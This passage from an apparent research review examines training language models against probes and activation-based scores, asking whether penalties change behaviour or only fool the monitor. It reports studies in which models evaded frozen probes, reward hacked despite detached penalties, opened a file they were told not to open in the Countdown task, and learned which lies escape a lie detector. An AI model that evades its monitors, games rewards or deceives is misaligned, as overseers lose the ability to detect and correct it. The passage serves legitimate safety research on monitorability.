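The last row subtracts false claims that the model fixed or retracted and adds true claims that it wrongly changed. The 35 points arise because the model makes fewer unsupported claims in the rest of an answer after a correction appears in it. It also makes slightly fewer claims overall, about 59 per answer instead of 64.

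Much of this reduction needs no reinforcement learning. The original model already achieved about 31 percent when the same probes flagged claims and its own corrections were placed in the text. Only the 10-point part remains when the trained model is used without the probes. That part doesn't come from making fewer claims, since their number hardly changed (63.4 against 63.6). Supervised fine-tuning on the correction and retraction examples gave an overall reduction of 39 percent but did not improve the model's unaided answers, although the team evaluated only one such run.

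Gemini labelled the training data and graded the results, so any systematic errors it makes would affect both. Prasad and colleagues also audited the labels by hand.

### Whether the probes still worked

The team ran the classification probe on the trained model's own activations with the threshold still at 0.7, which makes it a frozen reader at L1. When corrections stayed out of the answers, 88 percent of its flags were right, and it caught 61 percent of the unsupported claims, almost the same as the 62 percent implied by the counts from before training. The number of missed claims should have risen if the model had learned to evade the probe, but it fell from 6.6 to 6.2 per answer.

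With corrections placed in the text, the share of errors caught fell from 62 to 56 percent, though the number missed still fell from 5.0 to 4.2. The share fell because detectable errors disappeared faster than the others. Perhaps corrections make the model drop claims it is unsure of, leaving the errors it makes confidently. These figures all use one threshold, so they don't show whether the AUROC changed.

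The model was trained directly against the reward probes, and the evidence about them is weaker. Prasad and colleagues used these probes to choose the best of 32 continuations from the trained model, with the probes reading either the trained model's activations or the original model's. Either way, about 55 percent of the caught claims were fixed or correctly retracted. They conclude that the probes rank continuations the same way whichever model's activations they read.

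Choosing among 32 continuations raised the original model's success rate from 17 to 31 percent. After training, a single continuation already succeeded 52 percent of the time, and choosing among 32 added only 3 points. Either the trained model's continuations were too alike for the choice to matter, or the probes' scores no longer separated the good ones from the bad. The second explanation would mean that training had produced text that gets around the probes, which reading the original model's activations would not reveal. The probes' scores on the remaining failures could help show which explanation is right.

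As a side effect, the trained model almost never maintained true claims that the classification probe had wrongly flagged, whereas the original model had maintained about 37 percent of them. This happened because maintaining a claim earned no reward, while any readable, specific attempt to change it earned some. The loss may be small, because the original model had also maintained 39 percent of the *false* claims in the training data, so maintaining a claim was weak evidence that it was true.

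Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe in this case, and they accept that more optimisation could change that.

### Reading the reward from the model in training

A frozen copy of the model takes extra memory and computation. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) instead computed the reward by applying probes to the activations of the model being trained. That model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved tasks by calling tools over several steps and was trained using GRPO with a reward at every step. The probes' weights stayed fixed, but the activations they read could drift during training.

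The probes estimate whether a step is correct, which is related to uncertainty but not the same. Kim and colleagues compared steps that smoothly continued an earlier mistake with steps that repaired it. Linear probes on the hidden state scored at or below chance, so as rewards they would have discouraged repairs. A probe on attention statistics, such as how much a step attends to earlier text, scored well above chance. PAIR therefore passes the hidden-state probe's score to a second linear classifier, which combines it with attention statistics from every layer.

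On ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks, training with PAIR gave a success rate of 0.450, compared with 0.388 when training rewarded only the final result. On the smaller GTA benchmark, the rates were 0.249 and 0.185. That is a difference of three or four tasks out of 53, and each rate varied by about 0.05 between runs.

Kim and colleagues also tried a geometric score as the reward, one that needs no labels and measures how the length and angle of the activation change from layer to layer. The score predicted whether a step was correct with an AUROC of 0.749 on GTA and 0.595 on ToolBench. Training with it as the reward gave success rates of 0.172 on GTA and 0.403 on ToolBench. Given the variation between runs, these rates are indistinguishable from those of the final-result reward.

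The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, determined whether PAIR worked. At 5 × 10⁻⁶ and above, the reward saturated within 100 steps, meaning that nearly every step scored close to the maximum or minimum. GRPO compares rewards within a group, so rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 show which answers to favour, but four rewards of 0.95 give no training signal. Task success also dropped sharply, so the extreme scores didn't reflect better work. The paper's appendices are inconsistent about a rate of 10⁻⁶. One lists it among the rates that saturated the reward, while the other reports only a less stable run with a slightly lower peak.

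At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, the reward did not saturate during the full 500 steps. Kim and colleagues explain that the model then changes too slowly to fool the probe in that time. A longer run might therefore still saturate the reward. They don't report the probes' accuracy on the trained model, so the unsaturated reward is the main evidence that the probes still worked. In preliminary runs, refitting the second classifier during training did not help, which is consistent with little drift at this learning rate.

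In nine runs with different settings, the best checkpoint was never the last one. It came at step 50 three times, between steps 100 and 400 five times, and at step 450 once. This is only weak evidence that the model had begun to exploit the probe, because if the ten checkpoints in each run were equally good, there would still be a 39 percent chance that the last one was never the best in nine runs.

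The saturated runs don't show whether the model wrote text that made the probes give wrong scores or whether its activations for the same text changed. Running the text through the original model would distinguish these explanations. Prasad and colleagues trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for 360 steps and don't report saturation, but their batches were thousands of times larger, so the comparison doesn't show that the frozen copy prevented saturation.

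### Rewarding similar activations

*Right Makes Might* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes Hidden-Align, an auxiliary loss that adds activation geometry directly to the training objective. The loss is an attached score that favours similar activations among correct answers. It is relevant here because it is used alongside an ordinary reward for correct answers, but it is not evidence about detached scores.

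For each mathematics problem, the model samples ten solutions and a program checks them. The loss uses the last-layer activation $h_i$ at the token just before the final answer begins, and averages over the set $P$ of pairs of correct solutions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\cos} \;=\; 1-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\cos(h_i,h_j)$$

At that point, correct solutions already have an average cosine similarity of about 0.84. Wang and colleagues argue that the remaining variation reflects different routes to the answer, and that removing it gives the model a steadier basis for its decision. With a loss weight of 0.001, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 52.0 to 58.2 percent. A weight of 0.01 made training diverge.

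The loss and EigenScore both depend on nearly the same quantity, the similarity between the activations of different solutions. Suppose ten correct solutions have activations of length 1, and every pair has the same cosine $c$. Their Gram matrix has one eigenvalue of $1+9c$ and nine of $1-c$. Raising $c$ from 0.84 to 0.95 lowers EigenScore from about −1.4 to −2.5, even though all ten solutions remain correct. This calculation applies EigenScore at the token the loss acts on. The original score uses a middle layer at the end of the answer, where the effect could be much smaller.

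This could help or harm detection, depending on whether the wrong answers stay scattered. If they do, the gap between known and unknown answers widens. Wang and colleagues give one encouraging example, a geometry problem that each model attempted 32 times. The comparison model, trained without the loss, gave the right answer 11 times and the same wrong answer 8 times. The model trained with Hidden-Align was right 26 times, and no wrong answer dominated. One problem can't establish the general pattern, and they did not test an uncertainty detector on the trained models.

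### Spectral quantities in the reward

Effective rank has also been used in reinforcement learning, but as something to increase. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, compute it from the hidden states of a single response and treat a high value as a sign of exploration. They also track how fast effective rank changes as the response grows, and whether that change is speeding up. Their method, VERL, uses effective rank and its rate of change to adjust the *advantage*, which sets how strongly training favours an answer, and uses the acceleration to balance the two. A signal used this way acts like a detached score.

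If high effective rank means uncertainty, VERL rewards the model for being uncertain. The 2025 version of the work, *Beyond the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, presents the bonus as a way to prevent overconfidence. It also reports that during ordinary GRPO training, which rewarded neither quantity, high effective rank sometimes accompanied errors, while the acceleration separated correct from incorrect responses more consistently.

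VERL improved accuracy across several models, by up to 21.4 percentage points on one set of Chinese university entrance questions. That result doesn't show whether effective rank still indicates uncertainty. If the bonus raised effective rank equally for right and wrong responses, it could still be used with a new threshold. But if the model learned to raise it on any response, for instance by writing longer and more varied text, effective rank could also stop ranking responses by uncertainty, and a new threshold wouldn't fix that.

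Related methods have the same aim. *ReLaX* uses a linear system to approximate how hidden states evolve, then derives a measure, dynamic spectral dispersion, to guide training away from settling too early. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* adds an exploration strategy based on the model's representations. On a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this strategy did as well in 80 attempts per problem as a GRPO-trained version did in 256.

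Nobody appears to have tested any of these quantities as an uncertainty detector on the models it helped to train, so there is no direct evidence on whether a spectral measure still works after being used as a reward.

### Agreement without accuracy

All the training methods above depend on checked answers or labels at some stage. Other methods use no labels and reward the model for its confidence. One reward is *self-certainty*, which *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes as the divergence between the model's output distribution and a uniform distribution. Another is agreement among sampled answers.

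A simple model shows how agreement can produce uniform wrong answers. Let $p_a$ be the probability of answer $a$, and let its reward be the chance that another sample gives the same answer, which is also $p_a$. If training makes answers with above-average reward more likely, then

$$\frac{dp_a}{dt} \;=\; p_a\Big(p_a-\sum_b p_b^2\Big)$$

This equation does not depend on which answer is true. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40 percent of the time, the right answer 35 percent, and another wrong answer 25 percent. The average reward is 0.345, just below the right answer's reward of 0.35, so the right answer becomes slightly more likely at first. As the leading wrong answer becomes more likely, it raises the average above the right answer's reward, and the right answer becomes less likely. Eventually every sample gives the same wrong answer.

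Rewarding answers whose activations lie near the centre of their group can have the same effect. If identical answers have identical activations of length 1 and different answers have perpendicular ones, the inner product of an answer's activation with the group's average is $p_a$. The geometric reward in *Silence the Judge*, which favours central answers, could then become a vote for the most common answer. Real activations also reflect the reasoning, so in practice the inner product would match $p_a$ less closely.

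A penalty for leaving the original model helps only if it is strong. With two possible answers, the process settles where

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \;=\; \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\frac{2p-1}{\beta}$$

Here $p_0$ is the original probability of the leading answer and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. A 60/40 split stops at about 68/32 if $\beta$ is 1, but reaches nearly 100/0 if $\beta$ is 0.02, the weight that Prasad and colleagues used with their own reward. Real training scales rewards and penalties differently, so these numbers only illustrate the tendency.

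The same process raises accuracy wherever the most common answer is right, which is why such rewards can work. But it removes the disagreement between answers on every question. Ten identical activations of length 1 give an EigenScore of −5.99 whether the answer is right or wrong, so neither a new threshold nor a new function of the eigenvalues can separate right answers from wrong ones. A probe on a single answer's activations might still separate them.

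Two results fit this account, though neither isolates agreement. In the comparison in *Less Data Approximates More*, rewarding certainty in the output probabilities produced the highest certainty and the lowest accuracy. In an earlier version of their project, Prasad and colleagues used Gemma's written ratings of its own corrections as the reward, and the model hallucinated more after training. They attribute this to the ratings being poor at distinguishing good corrections from bad ones. They didn't repeat the run with their final method, but they did compare how well the probes and the ratings chose among 256 continuations from the original model. The probes' choices resolved 34 percent of the caught claims, and the ratings' choices resolved 22 percent.

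The way a method scales its rewards can make the problem worse. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) ranks a group of answers by the size of the gradients they produce, treating small gradients as a sign of quality. The best-ranked answer always gets +1 and the worst −1. This avoids the saturation seen with PAIR, because the rewards within a group always differ. But if all the answers in a group are wrong, one of them still gets the full reward.

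Rewarding variety instead has the opposite weakness. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that ordinary entropy can't distinguish a model that finds many correct solutions from one that makes many different mistakes. It proposes encouraging variety only among answers that a verifier accepts, which again requires a way to check them.

A reward based on checked answers may also limit the damage from a geometric agreement term. Wang and colleagues tested a version of their loss that pulled all solutions together, right or wrong, while keeping the ordinary reward for correct answers. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 42.6 percent, compared with 41.7 percent without the loss and 49.7 percent when it pulled only correct solutions together. Accuracy didn't collapse, but the loss had a very small weight, and the result doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers had become more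 alike.

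## What happens when gradients flow through the measured activations?

When gradients flow through the score, training can change the activations that produce it without changing the text. In most experiments of this kind, the original probe lost accuracy, often a lot, but a new probe fitted to the trained model worked about as well as the original had before training. These experiments used trained probes for harmfulness, dishonesty, rule-breaking, sycophancy and toxicity. None of them penalised a spectral measure or an uncertainty score, so applying their results to either is an inference.

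### Two terms in one gradient

The two-part gradient given earlier treats an answer's cost as a single number. In the full version, Fel and colleagues score every token. Let $z_t$ be the probe's score at token $t$, $\rho$ a function that turns the score into a cost, and $\gamma$ a discount that gives later tokens less weight. The expected cost is

$$\omega(\theta) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\rho(z_t)\Big]$$

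and its gradient for an answer $\tau$ to a prompt $x$ has the same two terms as before:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\omega \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\rho(z_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)\Big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\rho'(z_t)\,\nabla_\theta z_t\Big]$$

The first term makes costly answers rarer. The second lowers the score of an answer whose text stays fixed.

Suppose a model writes answer A half the time, with a score of 2, and answer B the other half, with a score of −1, so the average score is 0.5. The first term can lower the average to −1 by leading the model to write only B. The second term can lower it to −1 by reducing both scores by 1.5 while the model still writes A half the time. We therefore can't determine from a falling loss alone which of the two happened.

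The second term appears only when the score is attached. When a frozen copy of the model processes the text, $z_t$ depends on the text alone, so its derivative with respect to the trained weights is zero. When the model being trained processes its own text and the score is detached, the derivative exists but the training code omits it.

For a linear probe, $z_t = w\cdot h_t + b$, and the second term pushes each activation $h_t$ in the direction $-w$. This direction is the same at every token, in both harmful and harmless answers. The second term is also much more detailed than the first, because it gives a direction in several thousand dimensions at each token, while the first only multiplies the answer's log-probability gradient by a scalar penalty.

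### A fixed boundary and a moving one

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, by Libon and colleagues, relies on the second term. The team fitted probes on labelled answers, had the model write new answers, and applied this loss to them:

$$\mathcal{L} \;=\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\,1+z_k(h_t)\big) \;+\; \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

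Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of answer tokens and $K$ is the number of probes, usually 1 or 16. The first part is a hinge loss, so a token with a score of 2 has a loss of 3, and a token's loss is zero once every probe's score is −1 or lower. The second part, the KL anchor, penalises the model for departing from its original output probabilities on ordinary harmless instructions. It protects general ability but does not directly limit what changes on harmful prompts.

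As Libon and colleagues describe this method, the model samples its answers, and the gradient then flows only through the activations on those answers. The probe loss doesn't directly favour one answer over another, so behaviour can change only because the same weights and activations also determine what the model writes next. Fel and colleagues, however, describe the method as keeping both gradient terms.

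For harmfulness, they trained Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and a Llama 3 8B Instruct model whose refusals they had removed. With frozen probes, the probe loss went to zero, but the average StrongREJECT score stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. This score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how useful an answer is for a harmful purpose. On 40 held-out harmful requests, training against a frozen linear probe lowered Mistral's score from 0.73 to 0.61 and Llama's from 0.76 to 0.53. Training against a continuously updated linear probe lowered Mistral's to 0.06 and Llama's to 0.22.

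The frozen probes failed because the activations of harmful and harmless answers shifted together in the direction of $-w$ over the first few steps, until the harmful ones had crossed the boundary. The two groups remained separable, but the boundary was now in the wrong place. A continuously updated probe is trained for another 500 to 2,000 steps after each model update, on the current model's activations for the same labelled answers. Shifting all the activations together then does little to evade the probe, because the boundary moves with them. Updated linear probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees over the run.

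The models rarely became less harmful by refusing. At the selected checkpoints, at most 1 percent of answers were explicit refusals, many turned the request into something harmless, and a large share were broken text, particularly on Mistral. The reduction in harmfulness was also easy to undo. Further fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the harmfulness score of a Llama model trained against 16 updated probes from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its ordinary safety training, stayed at about 0.12.

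To improve honesty, the team trained Qwen3-14B for 30 steps against probes in 16 layers, updating the probes during training. They used 100 prompts from MASK to measure how often the model's answers under pressure agreed with its stated beliefs. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe per layer, 0.70 with 16 nonlinear ones and 0.75 with 16 linear ones. These figures are probably somewhat high because the team chose the best checkpoint using the same 100 prompts, but a rise of 16 to 28 points is too large for that choice to explain all of it. They report frozen-probe runs only for harmfulness, so it is unclear how much of the honesty gain depends on updating the probes.

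Linear probes fitted from scratch on the selected models could still detect both properties. For harmfulness, their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training, on a dataset of lies that models were instructed to tell. On the MASK answers, where honesty had improved, fresh probes were already weaker before training, with an AUROC of 0.73, and dropped only slightly afterward, to between 0.69 and 0.72.

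A fresh probe may also detect something broader than the behaviour. In one example, the trained Llama model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb" dessert, and a fresh harmfulness probe scored the word "bomb" highest. If the probe partly detects the topic, a high AUROC after training doesn't guarantee that it would detect this model's own harmful answers.

### What happened to the original probe

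Fel and colleagues reran the harmfulness method on the same two models, then applied the probe fitted before training, unchanged, to the trained models' activations for 1,000 held-out answers. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. Updating the probe used in the loss did not affect this drop, though it had greatly changed behaviour. A newly fitted linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86.

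When the same kind of probe was used as a detached reward, the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. The two methods also produce different text, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the gradient through the activations. A further test started with a loss that lowers harmfulness only through the model's token probabilities, with a frozen copy doing the scoring, and then added the hinge loss on the trained model's own activations. On Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.82 without the hinge loss and 0.67 with it. On Llama, it was 0.84 without and 0.74 with. This is the best evidence that the second gradient term itself lowers the probe's AUROC, though each of these settings had only one seed.

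The simple shift that Libon and colleagues found can't by itself explain the lower AUROC, because moving every activation by the same amount leaves the ranking intact. The hinge loss offers a plausible explanation. If harmful tokens score 2 on average and harmless ones −1.5, the harmless tokens are already below the margin of −1, so the loss stops pushing them, while the harmful ones have to fall to −1. The gap between the groups shrinks from 3.5 to 0.5, and normal variation between tokens then makes their scores overlap more, which lowers AUROC. Libon and colleagues plotted the first five steps, while Fel and colleagues measured after 50. The rerun also sampled only harmful prompts for its updates, whereas the original method mixed in harmless ones, so there was less to shift the harmless answers by the same amount as the harmful ones.

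The penalty used activations from layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward because the gradient also passes back through the earlier layers. Moving a fixed monitor to a neighbouring layer would therefore not have restored its accuracy. In the Mistral run that continued to 400 updates and ended with an AUROC of 0.30, a nonlinear probe improved on a refitted linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in a control without the penalty, so the information had mostly moved to other linear directions.

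Activations also grew longer. To keep training stable, the code excluded tokens from the penalty if their activations were more than twice the original median length. Long runs pushed tokens past that limit, so a low loss could mean that activations had grown too long to be penalized. Longer activations would also raise a spectral measure that depends on scale, such as the hidden score, even if the angles between tokens stayed the same. This follows from the formula, but nobody computed the score in the harmfulness runs.

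### The same comparison under reinforcement learning

Fel and colleagues found a similar split in the Countdown task, with three seeds per method. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave an interval containing the target, and the target itself was in a file the model was told not to open. The model also had a permitted shortcut, because the target was always the lowest number in the interval. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates.

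The penalty used the highest probe score at any token of an attempt, compared with the other 31 attempts in its group. The team tried an attached score, a detached score from the model in training, and a score from a separate frozen model. All three nearly eliminated the forbidden behaviour, and the rate of honest solutions reached 0.96 to 0.98. By update 150, the original probe's balanced accuracy had fallen from 0.98 to 0.57 with the attached score, and to between 0.87 and 0.90 with the others. An attached score can therefore change behaviour as intended and still ruin the original probe, although refitting restored balanced accuracy to between 0.97 and 0.98 in every case.

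Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct classifications in each of the two groups, so it depends on the threshold as well as the direction. A score of 0.57 could come from a simple shift in activations across the threshold, and a new threshold might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. The team also tested the probes on attempts by the original model, which each trained model then re-read. This was sensible because the trained models rarely opened the file themselves, but it means the scores measure whether a trained model represents the original model's rule-breaking. Its representation of a rare violation of its own might look different.

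### How a direction can turn without breaking the probe

How far the concept's direction rotates is a poor predictor of whether the old probe fails, as it was in the earlier work on unsafe requests. In the harmfulness runs, Fel and colleagues tracked the direction from the average safe answer to the average harmful one. Training with an attached score rotated it by up to 62 degrees on Mistral and 58 on Llama. Training with a detached reward, read from a frozen copy of the model, also rotated it by about 50 degrees on Mistral, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84 there.

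A simplified case with two coordinates shows how this is possible. Suppose the probe uses only the first coordinate, and the harmful and safe averages differ by $(1, 0)$ before training. If training changes the difference to $(1, 1.2)$, the direction turns by 50 degrees, but the gap along the first coordinate stays the same, so the probe works as well as before. If training instead changes the difference to $(0.3, 0.55)$, the direction turns by 61 degrees, only slightly more, but the gap along the first coordinate shrinks by 70 percent. With normally distributed scores and an unchanged spread, an AUROC of 0.87 would then fall to 0.63.

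The attached penalty can be expected to cause the second kind of change because its loss applies directly to the probe's coordinate, whereas ordinary drift isn't directed at that coordinate. These runs also show that the angle alone is a weak basis for estimating a frozen probe's accuracy. The rough formula used earlier for GRPO and DPO assumes equal spread in every direction. Given a refitted AUROC of 0.86, it estimates a frozen-probe AUROC of 0.76 after a 50-degree rotation and 0.69 after 62 degrees. The actual AUROC was higher than the estimate in the first case and lower in the second.

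The result also depends on what the penalty measures. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, Fel and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B with DPO and a penalty for 975 steps, far longer than the 50 updates above. The penalty targeted how strongly the model's preference between two answers depended on the sycophancy direction, so the model could satisfy it by no longer using the information. The code also re-estimated that direction every ten steps. The original reader's AUROC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a refitted linear probe separated the test cases perfectly. However, this was a single run, and its test cases were template replies such as "I stand corrected", which are easy to tell apart.

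### Two meanings of "still monitorable"

Libon and colleagues conclude that training against probes preserves monitorability, while Fel and colleagues, who reran the method, report that it substantially degrades the original monitor. Fresh linear probes for harmfulness performed similarly in both papers, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 in the first and 0.84 to 0.86 in the second. The conclusions differ because Libon and colleagues count a property as monitorable if someone can fit a new probe to the trained model (L2 in the scheme of monitoring levels), whereas Fel and colleagues put more weight on the original probe used unchanged (L1).

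Which meaning matters depends on the situation. A developer who has the trained weights, labelled examples and a reason for suspicion can refit the probe before release. Someone who relies on a fixed probe as an alarm during training can't wait for a refit, and would see fewer alarms whether or not the behaviour had improved. With the Mistral model at 0.30, the probe would have been worse than no alarm, because it ranked harmful answers below safe ones.

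For uncertainty, the more favourable meaning is harder to rely on, because the labels needed for refitting go out of date as the model learns. Over 30 or 50 steps, a model's knowledge may change so little that the old labels remain nearly right, but in longer training someone would have to retest what the model knows before each refit.

### When the penalty is weak

The original probe doesn't always fail so badly. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, on 10,000 toxic online comments. They added an attached penalty equal to a linear probe's estimated probability of toxicity. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 35%. On 100 test prompts, that is a difference of three replies, well within chance. After fine-tuning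 with the penalty, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after fine-tuning without it. Retrained probes reached 0.973.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that training lowered the probe's scores while mostly keeping their order, so a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. Their loss makes this likely because it applied the probe to the average activation of a whole training batch, so each token's activation received an identical push. That favours a common shift, unlike a hinge loss, which stops pushing at a different point for each token. Strengthening the penalty didn't consistently reduce toxic replies. With ten probes averaged together, the share of toxic replies stayed between 0.36 and 0.42 as the penalty's weight rose from 1 to 1,000.

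Wehner and Fritz also used the probe without passing gradients through it. The original model wrote five replies to each prompt, the probe picked the least and most toxic, and DPO trained the model to prefer the less toxic one. Toxic replies fell from 0.23 to 0.14 with one probe and 0.15 with ten, and the probes used to pick the replies still had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.987. Oddly, detection was worst when a text classifier, not a probe, chose the pairs, with retrained probes reaching an AUROC of only 0.770. Wehner and Fritz propose that choosing pairs by probe encourages the model to keep the features that the probe uses.

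Noise is at least as good an explanation. Each condition had one seed, and only 11 percent of the replies were toxic after classifier-based training. If the AUROC came from the same 100 replies, it was based on only 11 toxic ones, and its standard error would be about 0.09. The retrained probes also did worse than the older held-out probes (0.770 against 0.866), which is hard to explain if the retraining had enough data.

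The table shows the results for studies that tested both kinds of reader. The reference is the original model, except in the toxicity row with a penalty, where it is a model fine-tuned without the penalty. The Countdown values are balanced accuracies, and all others are AUROCs.

| Experiment | Use of the score | Reference | Original reader | Refitted reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 150 updates | Attached | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
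| Countdown, 150 updates | Reward only | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmfulness, 50 updates | Attached | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmfulness, Mistral, 400 updates | Attached | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.83–0.87 |
| Sycophancy, 975 steps | Attached, penalising dependence | 0.981 | 0.931 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, one probe | Attached, batch average | 0.974 | 0.942 | 0.973 |
| Toxicity, one probe | Choice of DPO pairs | Not reported | 0.977 | 0.926 |

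### Detaching the score is no guarantee

Models can learn to evade a probe even when no gradients pass through it, though a developer might conclude otherwise from the table. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) subtracted a probe's score from the reward without passing any gradient through the probe, and most of the models still learned to reward hack. These models first exploited mistakes that the probe had made from the start. Later, once reward hacking was already common, their internal representations shifted so that the probe no longer caught it. Both stages occurred within the first 200 steps.

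The first gradient term contains nothing that directly lowers the score of a fixed text, so the shift must have been indirect. Updates favouring low-scoring attempts may also change how the model encodes similar attempts, and these changes may add up. The result may differ from Countdown's because the pressure lasted longer. In Countdown, the forbidden behaviour almost disappeared within ten updates, and the penalty vanished in any group whose attempts all earned the same reward. A model that keeps hacking under a constant penalty has far more time to drift away from the probe. This explanation is untested, but it suggests monitoring the behaviour as well as the gradient path, because a detached penalty that has failed to stop the behaviour may gradually disable the probe.

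Computing the score with a frozen copy of the model keeps training from changing the model that reads the text, but training can still make the text itself worse. In Fel and colleagues' longest harmfulness runs with such a reward, the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.85 after 400 updates on Mistral and 0.86 after 1,000 on Llama. By then the models responded to harmful prompts with long moralising monologues or chains of refusals, and Mistral answered only 40 percent of a set of safe prompts and Llama 58 percent.

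### Using the gradient to strengthen the signal

Training through an attached score doesn't have to make detection harder. The penalties above push scores down everywhere, whereas a detector's training loss uses labels to push them apart. For a token with label $y$, which is 1 if the content is hallucinated and 0 otherwise, the derivative of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the detector's score $z$ is $\sigma(z)-y$, where $\sigma(z)$ is the predicted probability. Training therefore raises the score on hallucinated tokens and lowers it on the rest. *RAGognizer* (2026) passes this gradient through the hidden states into the language model's earlier layers, while also training the model to predict text. The gradient follows the same path as in the harmfulness experiments, but the aim is the opposite, to make hallucinated and faithful content easier to separate.

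The evidence closest to the question of uncertainty comes from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), in which models trained together with hallucination probes seemed to become more cautious, although the probe loss did not target the text they wrote. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B confidently named the wrong referee. The version trained with a probe also gave a wrong name but immediately added that it couldn't confirm the answer. The evidence is a few selected examples, and the effect appeared only when the probe read the last layer and the training put little weight on preserving the original outputs.

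A penalty on uncertainty would be a harder case than a penalty on harm. A model asked for something harmful can nearly always lower its score by writing something harmless instead. A model that lacks a fact has no such option unless it is free to abstain, and changing its activations will not supply the fact. If the penalty lowers the score on those questions anyway, the probe's reading has probably changed even though the model still lacks the fact. This is an inference from experiments whose monitoring results come from models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, mostly after 30 to 400 updates and often with a single seed. Larger models or longer runs could find ways around a probe that did not appear in these experiments. Fel and colleagues' theoretical work on re-encoding suggests this too, since some forms of circumvention develop more slowly than others.

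## Do penalties change the behaviour or only the reading?

When training penalises a detector's score, the model can lower that score by dropping the unwanted behaviour, by writing versions of it that the detector misses, or by encoding the same text differently. Developers want only the first. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), by Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, trained models against deception probes. According to a summary of that work in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), by Wong, Engels and Nanda, both reward penalties and gradients through the probe can lead a model either to become honest or to evade the probe. The experiments below suggest what determines which of these happens. They used trained probes, mostly for lying, sycophancy or reward hacking, and no spectral measures.

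### A detector that only labels the data

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used the detector to influence the model indirectly, through reviewers. They imagined a developer with a few careful reviewers, who prefer the truth, and many cheap ones, who prefer a lie unless something alerts them to it. A linear probe on the middle-layer activation at an answer's last token flags suspected lies for careful review. A truthful answer scores 1 point, a lie the probe misses scores 2, and a lie it catches scores −1.

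These points determine which answer in each pair a simulated reviewer prefers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is then trained on these preferences, either directly with DPO or with GRPO and a separate reward model that learns to predict them. The detector plays no further part in training, and its reported scores come from the original model's activations, so the trained model can evade the detector only by writing different text.

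Each of the 65,000 examples contains some facts and a question about them. In one, an app's log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer is that nothing unusual has happened.

With GRPO, how often the trained model lied depended sharply on the share of lies the detector caught. The model lied in 8 percent of its answers when the detector caught 95 percent of lies, and in 93 percent when it caught 57 percent. The shift between low and high rates of lying came at a detection rate of roughly 70 percent.

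That is surprisingly high. If the detector caught a random share $t$ of lies, the average lie would earn

$$2(1-t)-t \;=\; 2-3t$$

and honesty, which earns 1, would pay better whenever $t$ exceeded one third. At 57 percent, a random lie would earn only 0.29. The model must therefore have learned which lies escape, and the gap between 33 and 70 percent gives a rough idea of how much that knowledge was worth. The calculation treats the reward model as a perfect copy of the points, which it isn't.

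DPO never produced this collapse, and its models lied in fewer than 25 percent of answers at realistic detection rates. DPO trains on fixed answer pairs, so the model can't try several lies and learn which ones score well. Cundy and Gleave note that the DPO models' rate of lying roughly tracks how often the reviewers preferred a lie. By their figures, a detection rate of 82 percent should give about 17 percent lies, and the DPO model lied in 15 percent of answers. But the original Llama model lied in 22 percent, so DPO mostly avoided increasing the lying.

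A penalty for moving away from a reference model also reduced undetected lies under GRPO, as long as the reference was honest. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, the share of undetected lies was about 90 percent at penalty weights below 0.05 and fell towards zero as the weight rose. At a weight of 0.001, every answer followed one evasive template, which began with "Initial reports suggest" and included a few words from the context. The penalty mattered much less with a detector that caught about 90 percent of lies.

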